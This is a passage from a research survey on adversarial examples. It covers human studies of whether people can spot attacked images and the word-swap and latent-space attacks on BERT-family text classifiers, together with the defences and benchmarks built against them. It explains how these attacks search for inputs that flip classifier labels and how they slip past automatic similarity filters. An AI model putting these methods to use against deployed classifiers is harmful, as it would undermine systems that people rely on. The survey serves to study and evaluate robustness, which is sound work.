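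The real share of failures may be higher. The researchers left out most of ImageNet's classes because untrained people struggle with fine distinctions such as dog breeds, but the attack with similar targets often relies on those distinctions. If someone prompts Stable Diffusion for one breed of terrier and the classifier labels the image as a closely related breed, the generator may have drawn that second breed, and most people could not tell. The 9% also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way if everyone saw the same 60 images.

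Collins and colleagues point out that an attacker could look through the images and discard the failures. That would work for someone who needs only a few usable images, but it does not correct a success rate calculated over all the images.

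## Whether people can spot adversarial images

Researchers who make adversarial photographs often describe their changes as imperceptible. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, wrote that few researchers had tested this on people, and proposed a standard experiment called SCOOTER. The full study, *SCOOTER*, cites 16 attack papers, of which three did not check image quality, six used only automatic scores, and seven used human raters. The list omits the crowdworker studies by Poursaeed and colleagues and by Dunn and colleagues.

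The full study mainly criticises how researchers ran the human tests. Most left out at least one safeguard, such as calculating in advance how many people they needed, screening them, or checking that they paid attention. The claim that no earlier study gave statistically significant results goes too far. Workers picked out Song and colleagues' GAN digits about 77% of the time, and at that rate even 100 independent answers would be enough to rule out guessing. The criticism of the tests matters more when a study reports that people could not see a difference.

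### Screening and questions

Fazlija and colleagues planned to recruit 690 people per attack. Six hundred would be enough to collect ten ratings for each of 3,000 attacked images, and the other 90 would make up for unusable answers. Participants would move a slider from −100 (certain the image was unmodified) to +100 (certain it was modified). The full study used 50 to 74 people per attack and replaced the slider with five choices, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real".

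The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service. They first had to pass a colour-blindness test, because many attacks change colours. They then had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs, which a person has an 11% chance of doing by guessing. In the main task they rated 106 pictures one at a time. Fifty were real photographs, 50 were attacked images, and six were attention checks, such as a picture with written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six checks.

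Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs test, five failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out for other reasons, including technical problems.

This procedure measures what alert and capable viewers notice. The researchers advertised the task with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", described typical signs of editing in the instructions, and rewarded correct answers with a leaderboard. The pairs test also removed people who were bad at spotting edits, though this may have mattered little. Adding seven people who had found only four of the six edited pictures changed the average rating of one attack's images from −1.67 to −1.65.

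### What a small study can miss

Suppose ten judges each see 50 pairs of images and have to say which image in each pair an attacker made. Guessing would get half of their 500 answers right. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the share correct is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The judges must get more than about 54.4% right for a conventional test at the 5% level to show that they beat guessing. If their true detection rate is 56.3%, one study in five will fail to show this.

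The answers are unlikely to be independent, because all ten judges see the same 50 pairs and most judges will spot a badly distorted image. If two judges' answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 answers carry as much information as 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 179, independent ones. The study would then miss a true detection rate of about 60% one time in five. If the judges always agreed, it would miss a true rate of 70% just as often.

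A result of 52% in such a study would be consistent with both guessing and a modest ability to detect the attack, so it would not show that people can't tell the images apart. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 47.6% to 56.4%. A smaller study would make a "no significant difference" result more likely, whatever people could see.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the researcher who claims there is no difference. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points either side of 50%. They must then rule out both a true rate of 45% or less and a true rate of 55% or more, which in practice means that the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between those limits.

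With 500 independent answers and a result of 52%, that interval runs from 48.3% to 55.7%, so the study establishes neither a difference from guessing nor equivalence to it. With 5,000 answers it runs from 50.8% to 53.2%, so the judges would be slightly but measurably better than guessing, though the images would still count as equivalent within the chosen margin. Ten judges who each rate 50 images are too few, because even if every judge guessed, the study would establish equivalence only about 45% of the time.

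SCOOTER uses an equivalence test to check whether the average ratings of real and attacked images are within 0.2 points of each other on the five-point scale. To choose this margin, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from the participants in each of their first three experiments. The average rating of real photographs varied by almost 0.2 points either way between groups. The margin therefore reflects how much the ratings fluctuate, which may differ from the smallest gap that would matter to an attacker.

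The groups also overlapped, because any two groups of 50 drawn from 61 people share at least 39 members. Their averages therefore differ less than those of separately recruited groups would. Correcting for this roughly doubles the typical fluctuation, from about 0.03 to 0.06.

Fifty participants should still be enough. Individual ratings of real photographs had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If attacked images looked exactly like real ones, one person's two averages would typically differ by 1.3 × √(2/50), or 0.26. Averaging over 50 people reduces that to about 0.04, so an attack that left no visible trace would easily pass the test.

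### Seven attacks on a robust classifier

The researchers took 2,966 photographs that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly with high confidence, and ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks against the model. Of the colour attacks, SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool gives each region colours taken from similar objects in other photographs. The diffusion attacks were DiffAttack, the content-based attack, and AdvPP, which samples images that should keep the original's meaning.

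In these six experiments, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings. A seventh experiment, with 50 more people, tested GA-DMI-FSA, which designs images to fool other networks and relies on them also fooling the target network. It comes from the attack framework that won a 2021 contest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes that contest, which allowed large, visible changes as long as people could still recognise the picture.

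| Attack | Images that fooled the network | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Content-based attack | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

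Every attack failed the equivalence test, with gaps 5 to 14 times the permitted margin. A failed test does not by itself prove that people saw a difference, but these gaps are far larger than sampling error could explain.

AdvPP and the content-based attack also made people less sure about the real photographs. Participants in those two experiments spent over 8 seconds on each picture, compared with about 6 seconds in the main study's other four experiments.

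The researchers concluded that an attack's success against the network does not correlate with how imperceptible it is, but in their figures the more successful attacks appear to have been easier to see. Ranking the seven attacks by success rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much people thought the images had been modified, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Seven attacks are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if fooling a robust network takes larger changes.

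The target network's robustness may also explain why the results contradict earlier claims that the changes are imperceptible. Many of the original papers attacked undefended networks, which smaller changes might fool. The researchers raised this possibility but did not repeat the human study with images made against an undefended network.

Participants judged only whether a picture looked modified. The study's definition of an unrestricted adversarial example also requires people to give the attacked image its original label, but the study didn't ask participants to name the object. This gap matters most for the content-based attack, which produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. It matters less for recolouring, because a recoloured lizard can look obviously edited and still be recognisable as a lizard.

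### Automatic scores and an AI judge

The researchers compared the human ratings with automatic scores, including a Fréchet distance calculated like FID but with features from a newer network. Natural Color Fool had the best Fréchet score (147) and AdvPP the worst (1,865), but people found Natural Color Fool the easiest of the six to spot and AdvPP the hardest.

Some of this reversal may come from unequal set sizes, because the researchers used every successful image from each attack, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 240 for AdvPP. Scores that compare each attacked image with its own original avoid that problem, but they did little better. TOPIQ, the most consistent of 15 such scores, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SemanticAdv and at most 0.27 for any of the other five attacks.

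The researchers also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, the participants' instructions and asked it to rate each picture on the same scale. It rated 95.8% of real photographs positively. The share of attacked images it rated as modified varied widely.

| Attack | Rated as modified by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
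| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Content-based attack | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |

GPT-4o's judgements were close to people's on the four attacks it caught most often. On AdvPP, it tended to label images "real", while people tended to label them "modified". So people can probably spot an attack that GPT-4o catches, but they may also spot one that it misses. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with $293 for a human study, so it could be used to screen out obvious failures first. Newer models may judge the harder images better.

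### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues designed a contest in which attacked images did not have to look untouched (*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, a task chosen because people find it easy. Attackers could take new photographs, edit old ones, render a scene in 3D or use a generative model (Brown and Olsson, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, 2018).

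At least three people would label each submission. An image counted only if all of them answered "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other, and were confident that nobody else on the panel would disagree. The bird or bicycle also had to be fully visible, fill at least half the picture, and not be a toy or a drawing, though photorealistic renderings were allowed. This is a stricter test of label validity than the majority vote Song and colleagues used with their workers, but it does not test indistinguishability.

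The classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It was not penalised for abstaining on an attacker's image, but one confident mistake on a valid image would defeat it. If classifiers had not been allowed to abstain, an attacker could have beaten any imperfect one by finding a single ordinary photograph that it got wrong. To prevent a classifier from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

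Attackers would have full access to the code and the trained model. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers.

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small pixel changes, and the third shifted and rotated the picture. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on the bird-or-bicycle images after it abstained on a fifth of them. The figures come from the contest's online repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*.

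| Classifier | Clean images | Shifts and rotations | l-infinity attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks. Brown and colleagues showed that a classifier could stop both pixel attacks just by adding random noise to its input and rounding its output to 0 or 1. The noise disrupted one attack, and the rounding hid the gradient that the other needed.

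*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, includes examples of attacked bicycles with obvious features of a bird, and attacked birds with features of a bicycle. A unanimous panel might have rejected such images as ambiguous, which is why the panel mattered.

The full contest seems never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers announced that they were checking Qin and Uesato's claim to have solved the warm-up and preparing to launch. The repository last changed on 17 September 2020, according to both Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the listing in Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025. So the contest produced a careful method for checking labels, but no result on whether any classifier can withstand unrestricted attacks.

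### Suspicion and comparison with an original

Whether an adversarial image must be indistinguishable from a real one depends on the attacker's goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) separates attackers who must alter an example given to them from those who can submit their own input. Some attackers in the second group need an input that looks real to a person, while others need only the right content, such as any picture of a cat.

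The case for requiring adversarial inputs to be indistinguishable from harmless ones is strongest when an attacker alters a known image, because somebody may have the original. *SoK* (2024), a framework for studying what attackers know, extends the requirement to every kind of attacker by imagining a human-like judge who tries to tell the two apart. SCOOTER is a practical version of that test, but it is too lenient when someone can compare the altered image with the original, because its participants saw each picture alone. Anyone who saw the original beside the content-based attack's version would notice the change.

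SCOOTER may be too strict a test for attacks in which the attacker submits a new picture. It instructed participants to mark photographs with social-media filters or unusual colours as modified. People post such photographs every day, so a viewer can be certain that a picture has been edited without suspecting an attack.

Attacks are probably also rarer in practice than in the experiment, where half the rated photographs were adversarial. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of attacked images and 10% of ordinary ones, and one image in 1,000 is an attack. The reviewer would raise about 125 false alarms for every attack caught, and might soon stop investigating pictures that merely look edited.

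There is less evidence about hurried or inattentive viewers. *SCOOTER* cites a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans*, which tested whether people under time pressure misclassify images altered by lp attacks. If they do, a brief glance does not reliably establish the correct label. Laidlaw and colleagues' workers saw each image for only one second and missed most of the changes, but they judged different attacks from SCOOTER's, so the shorter viewing time may not be the reason.

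In SCOOTER, faster participants tended to do better, perhaps because people who find a task easy finish it sooner. Removing more of the participants who showed signs of carelessness changed the average rating of attacked images by only about 0.015 points, but everyone in that comparison had already passed the attention checks. Participants in both studies knew they were looking for differences or edits, so neither study measured how often an unsuspecting viewer would notice an attack.

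## Fluent adversarial text against defended classifiers

An attacker can darken a pixel by a thousandth of its range without anyone noticing, but words are discrete, so readers can see any change to them. The altered text must therefore read well and still deserve its original label. Some attacks swap single words for synonyms, and most defences for text classifiers address these swaps. Other attacks rewrite whole sentences, often by changing a latent code.

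### Measuring a change to a text

A neural classifier turns each word into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and an lp norm can measure changes to those numbers. But a small ball around one word's embedding contains few other words' embeddings, so almost none of the points in it correspond to actual words.

The alternative, counting replaced words, does not track meaning either. Changing "Everyone should see this film" to "Everyone should miss this film" replaces one word and reverses the sentiment, while changing it to "Nobody should miss this film" replaces two words and preserves the sentiment.

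In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set several limits on attacks so that they could compare defences on equal terms. An attack may replace at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review, with up to 50 candidates for each word. News items average 44 words and reviews 208, so this allows about 13 replacements in a typical news item and 20 in a typical review. The new text must also score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns texts into vectors whose directions can be compared. Like LPIPS for images, this score measures resemblance, not whether the original label still applies.

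### Searching near a sentence's code

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for adversarial sentences in the latent space of a GAN. Besides the generator G, they trained an inverter I, a network that turns an input x back into a code, to minimise

‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · D( z, I(G(z)) )

averaged over real inputs x and random codes z. The first term is small when the generator can rebuild the input from its code. In the second, D measures how far a random code is from the one the inverter recovers after generation. For text they added an autoencoder that converts sentences to continuous vectors and back, because GANs have difficulty learning from discrete words.

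The attack then looks for the code z closest to I(x) for which

f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The search samples 100 codes close to I(x), decodes them and runs the classifier on each result. If no label changes, it widens the range slightly and samples again. A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it. Neither version needs the classifier's gradients.

Zhao and colleagues report how far the latent code moved instead of a success rate, because their search widens until it finds an example that fools the classifier. They attacked three undefended classifiers by changing the hypothesis in 1,260 sentence pairs from SNLI, the entailment dataset that Dia and colleagues later used.

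| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average change to the code | Share of pairs where it needed the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word, and a TreeLSTM follows its grammatical structure. In one pair, the premise has a man grilling and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", which contradicts it. Changing the hypothesis to "The person is walking a dog" made the LSTM answer "entailment". The search had to move further from the original, to "A man is winning a race", before the TreeLSTM answered "neutral". That sentence still contradicts the premise if both are about the same man, but it is hardly a version of the original hypothesis.

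In a pilot study with 20 pairs and four answers to each question, people judged 86% of the sentences made for the LSTM grammatical and 81% similar to the originals, compared with 78% and 58% for the TreeLSTM. If a defended classifier also forces the search further out, more of the sentences may lose their original meaning, and with it their label. Zhao and colleagues assumed that small changes to the code preserve the label and acknowledged that large ones may not, but they did not ask people to label the sentences.

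They also searched for English sentences that Google Translate mistranslated in October 2017. A translation has no class label, so they tested for a chosen property, such as a missing verb. The search turned "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" into "People sitting in a living room eating", and the German version lost the verb "eating". Other searches only found sentences whose correct translation contained a chosen German word, which exposed no fault. On images, the same method fooled undefended classifiers of digits and buildings. In a pilot study, people judged its digits more natural than those from a one-step gradient attack in 78% of answers.

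### Training on shifted embeddings

Adversarial training for text usually works as it does for images, except that PGD shifts a sentence's embeddings rather than an image's pixels, in steps of size α within a ball of radius ε. Zhu and colleagues introduced a less compute-intensive version, FreeLB, in 2020, mainly to raise accuracy on ordinary text.

Li and colleagues found that FreeLB was less robust because it kept its perturbations within a small ball. They trained it on AG News, a set of news items on four topics, and attacked it with TextFooler, which ranks the words in a text by importance and replaces them with near-synonyms. Accuracy under attack rose from 30.5% when the ball's radius, ε, was 0.01 to 45.8% when it was 1. Removing the limit gave the same 45.8%, because each step changes the perturbation by at most α, so a fixed number of steps already limits its size. They named the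 version without the ball FreeLB++ and increased its steps to 30 for AG News and 10 for film reviews.

### Certificates for synonyms

A certified defence for text usually starts from a list of synonyms for each word. Interval bound propagation draws a box around the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could output. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no combination of listed synonyms can change the prediction.

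SAFER applies randomised smoothing. It classifies many copies of the text with randomly chosen synonyms and derives a robustness certificate from the results. RanMASK hides random words instead, so it needs no synonym list.

A certificate based on a synonym list doesn't cover synonyms outside it, and an attacker can use a different thesaurus. Li and colleagues gave attackers and defenders different lists. When they let SAFER use the attacker's list, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Two other defences built on synonym lists, DNE and ASCC, gained 16 and 11 points. Rewriting the text can also change the order and number of words, which such a certificate doesn't cover either.

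### One benchmark on equal terms

Li and colleagues applied each defence to BERT, a pretrained language model, and attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. Their attacks were TextFooler, the similar TextBugger, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT itself to find replacement words that fit the context. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. The figures are accuracies.

| Data | Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
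|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| | PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| | FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| | SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| | RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| IMDB | None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| | PGD on embeddings | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
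| | FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
| | SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| | RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

FreeLB++, the benchmark team's own method, did best in five of the six attack columns but still lost 39 to 53 points to attacks that only swap words. *GenFighter* (2024), which presents a rival defence, reports that FreeLB++ did much worse on another language model, RoBERTa.

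SAFER and RanMASK can combine the predictions for their copies of a text by averaging the class scores, as in the table, or by majority vote. Voting raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.8% to 78.6%, but Li and colleagues warn that this gain may overstate its robustness. The attacks choose each replacement by how much it lowers the classifier's confidence, and a near-unanimous vote hardly changes until the majority flips, so the attacks have little to guide them. Pixel attacks had the same problem against the image defences with unusable gradients. Robustness within SAFER's own synonym list is a separate question that its certificate would settle, but the benchmark does not report certified accuracy.

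Results also vary between studies. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 49.9% for FreeLB on AG News under TextFooler, 18 points higher than Li and colleagues found. On IMDB, the two studies report nearly the same figure for FreeLB.

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler at its default settings on complete test sets and found that adversarial training on embeddings helped little. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, undefended BERT kept 6.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 8.7% for BERT trained with PGD and 8.6% for BERT trained with FreeLB. On SciTail, an entailment dataset, the figures were 44.5%, 50.2% and 47.0%, respectively.

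Wang and Lin's own method did better, with 43.3% on SST-2 and 54.5% on SciTail. It divides the class scores by a "temperature" of about 10 during training. The improvement may partly come from the same problem as with voting. With two classes, a score gap of 30 divided by 10 gives a confidence of 95%, but if the division stops after training, the same gap gives a confidence that rounds to 100%. Swapping words would then barely change the confidence that guides a greedy attack. Wang and Lin argue that their method corrects misleading confidence, but they report no attack adapted to it.

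### Moving embeddings back to a manifold

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, applied purification to text. A language model such as BERT encodes a whole text as one vector, and they trained a GAN to generate vectors like those of ordinary texts instead of modelling sentences directly.

These vectors form separate clusters, which a GAN with only a continuous code represents badly. The defence's generator therefore takes a cluster number as well as a code. As in Defense-GAN, the classifier receives the closest match found among the generator's outputs instead of the original. The defence finds this match by estimating the text's cluster and sampling several codes, without the gradient steps that Defense-GAN uses.

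Nguyen and Luu tested the defence under Li and colleagues' limits on three language models and added Yelp business reviews as a third dataset. PWWS is another synonym attack. Each cell shows accuracy without the defence, then with it.

| Data | Model | No attack | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 94.4 → 94.3% | 39.2 → 70.0% | 27.9 → 50.0% | 39.0 → 55.2% |
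| | RoBERTa | 95.0 → 95.0% | 44.1 → 68.3% | 34.5 → 54.0% | 44.5 → 56.7% |
| | XLNet | 94.8 → 94.6% | 34.4 → 66.9% | 28.0 → 54.2% | 37.9 → 56.5% |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.2 → 92.2% | 6.5 → 38.7% | 2.3 → 44.2% | 1.0 → 33.7% |
| | RoBERTa | 93.2 → 93.3% | 4.4 → 60.5% | 1.0 → 66.8% | 0.1 → 51.6% |
| | XLNet | 93.6 → 93.6% | 7.1 → 25.3% | 2.3 → 37.9% | 1.4 → 21.3% |
| Yelp | BERT | 95.3 → 95.2% | 13.7 → 36.8% | 10.5 → 40.9% | 2.8 → 28.6% |
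| | RoBERTa | 96.6 → 96.6% | 37.0 → 68.9% | 20.1 → 70.9% | 9.0 → 51.0% |
| | XLNet | 96.2 → 96.2% | 28.0 → 61.4% | 14.0 → 64.8% | 7.2 → 51.2% |

The projection barely reduced clean accuracy and beat SAFER, DNE and ASCC in 23 of the 27 comparisons under attack. Nguyen and Luu did not compare it with FreeLB++, which had similar results on BERT under TextFooler in the earlier benchmark (51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB). The two studies' undefended models differ by up to 9 points under that attack, so small gaps between the studies' results are weak evidence that one defence is better.

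Nguyen and Luu took all three attacks from a software library and adapted none of them to the projection. As well as repairing the embeddings, the defence may be making the confidence score less useful for guiding these attacks. If a word swap leaves a text in the same cluster, the projected vector may barely change, and the confidence score would then barely change either.

Two of Nguyen and Luu's experiments leave this possibility open. A GAN without cluster numbers rebuilt BERT's embeddings only somewhat less closely, but accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. Sampling more codes brings the projection closer to the original vector, but beyond a certain point it slightly reduced robustness. They attribute the first result to the GAN modelling separate clusters poorly, and the second to codes from improbable regions, where the generator may leave the true manifold.

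An adapted attack would look for a text whose vector is already close to the learned manifold but on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, as Jalal and colleagues did with images against Defense-GAN. Nguyen and Luu found that random synonym swaps barely changed the distance between a text's vector and the manifold, while BERT-Attack increased it. The defence exploits that increase, but a fluent rewrite might not cause one, and the projection would then have little to correct.

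### Rewriting whole sentences

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, generated adversarial text from scratch, as Song and colleagues had done with images. They trained a variational autoencoder to write reviews with a chosen sentiment that a classifier would mislabel. They used a separate discriminator for each sentiment to make the output resemble real reviews with that sentiment, so that the label stayed valid. They report a higher success rate than word replacement, but they attacked an ordinary convolutional network.

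*R&R* (2021) describes an attack that rewrites parts of a text and undoes changes that don't help, guided by a combined score for fluency, similarity and misclassification. It reports success rates 12.8 to 16.2 points above earlier attacks on three types of classifier.

The most detailed recent results on latent codes come from Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*. Their autoencoder reads with BERT and writes with GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. The attack adds random shifts with mean μ to a text's code, decodes the results and queries the classifier. It then moves μ towards the shifts that most reduced

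max( 0, log F(correct) − log F(best wrong) ) + λ · (1 − similarity)

where F is the classifier's confidence. The first part reaches zero once a wrong label wins, and the second penalises loss of meaning. Moraffah and Liu compared this attack with a GAN-based one that they credit to Zhao and colleagues. The results below are for BERT, and those for RoBERTa and XLNet are similar.

| Data | Success, latent shifts | Similarity | Success, GAN-based | Similarity |
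|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.2% | 0.72 | 70.2% | 0.62 |
| IMDB | 62.2% | 0.65 | 44.6% | 0.51 |
| Yelp | 66.9% | 0.71 | 38.6% | 0.48 |

The similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Even the better attack's averages are well below the 0.84 that Li and colleagues required of every attacked text, so many of these rewrites would have failed the benchmark's rules. Both faithful paraphrases and sentences with a new meaning can score low. On IMDB, the attack succeeded less often than TextFooler did against undefended BERT in Li and colleagues' test (88.8%), despite the looser standard.

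Newer language models write more fluently than these autoencoders. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes an attack that uses several of them to rewrite a text so that it keeps its meaning but another language model misclassifies it. The targets are zero-shot classifiers, which receive instructions and a text but no training for the task. Attacks on them do not test FreeLB, a synonym certificate or the manifold defence. Clean accuracy also matters, because classifiers make errors even without an attack. Wang and Lin found that two small generative models classified unaltered texts less accurately than BERT did.

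None of these results shows a latent-space attack beating a defended text classifier. Zhao and colleagues, Dia and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues attacked undefended models, and Moraffah and Liu's main results are for standard models. The attacks on defended models used word swaps. Moraffah and Liu's attack needs only class probabilities, so researchers could run it unchanged against FreeLB++ or the manifold defence. Against SAFER with majority voting, it would have as little information to guide its search as TextFooler does, and its failure would not show that the classifier labels paraphrases correctly.

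## What readers say about adversarial text

A text attack tries too many small changes for people to check each one, so attackers use automatic scores to reject changes that spoil a text's fluency or meaning. Three audits of this filtering used human readers and one used a dictionary. All four found that many supposedly successful examples had lost the original's meaning or label.

### How the automatic scores work

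Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N words the probability pᵢ, based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ )

Suppose the model gives the four words of "The film was dull" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If "superb" is as likely as "dull", "The film was superb" also has a perplexity of 4, although the sentiment is the opposite. Replacing "dull" with the rare word "soporific" would keep the sentiment, but if that word had a probability of 1/4,096, the perplexity would rise to 16.

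Embedding similarity compares meaning, at least in principle. A sentence encoder turns two texts into vectors u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = u·v / ( ‖u‖ ‖v‖ )

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way. An attack keeps a change only if the score stays above a threshold. Many attacks also limit the distance between the embeddings of the old and new words. Some run a grammar checker such as LanguageTool, which has thousands of hand-written rules.

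### Reversed meanings with high scores

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, searched for texts that would fool the similarity score instead of the classifier. He replaced words with their antonyms, but only where GPT-2 gave the new word at least about a seventh of the old word's probability. In one example, the premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the search changed the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The new sentence is grammatical, and its similarity score was 0.93, above the 0.84 that Li and colleagues required in their benchmark of text defences. The classifier correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but an attack that relied on these scores would have counted the change as a success.

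Negation causes the same problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differed only in the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

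Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this more systematically on news items from AG News. They replaced between one and ten words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as little as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and the threshold for attacks is often 0.85 or lower. They also put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form, and LanguageTool found an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

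Morris's results are more favourable to embedding similarity. With the same encoder, synonym swaps fooled classifiers more than twice as often as antonym swaps fooled the similarity score. But his antonym attack had to change three words, and many words have no antonym, which may explain part of the difference.

### Thresholds that match human judgement

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another synonym attack. For each attack and dataset, they showed 100 successful examples, each beside its original, to ten crowdworkers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One successful TextFooler example changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and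 surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The researchers avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people tend to say yes when two texts share most of their words. The 60.4% similarity that Dia and colleagues reported for their sentences may therefore be too high.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, switched to a different sentence encoder with a minimum similarity of 0.98, and added LanguageTool's grammar check. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT before and after these changes. MNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI, with texts from more varied sources.

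| Data | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it returned success rates to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker raised them by less than 2 points.

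Strict thresholds also reject good synonyms, so the fall in success does not measure how many of the original examples were invalid. Chiang and Lee found that word embeddings place forms of the same word, such as "film" and "films", closer together than true synonyms. A high threshold is therefore more likely to accept a wrong word form than a synonym, and LanguageTool misses many of these wrong forms.

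Loose thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict thresholds to both searches, GeneticAttack succeeded 12.0% of the time and TextFooler 10.6%.

### Examples that people rejected

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* test set by attacking five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, and filtering the results. They report that around 90% of the machine-made examples either changed the meaning or misled people too. Their breakdown for word-level attacks does not support that claim, because people never saw most of the examples that the filters removed.

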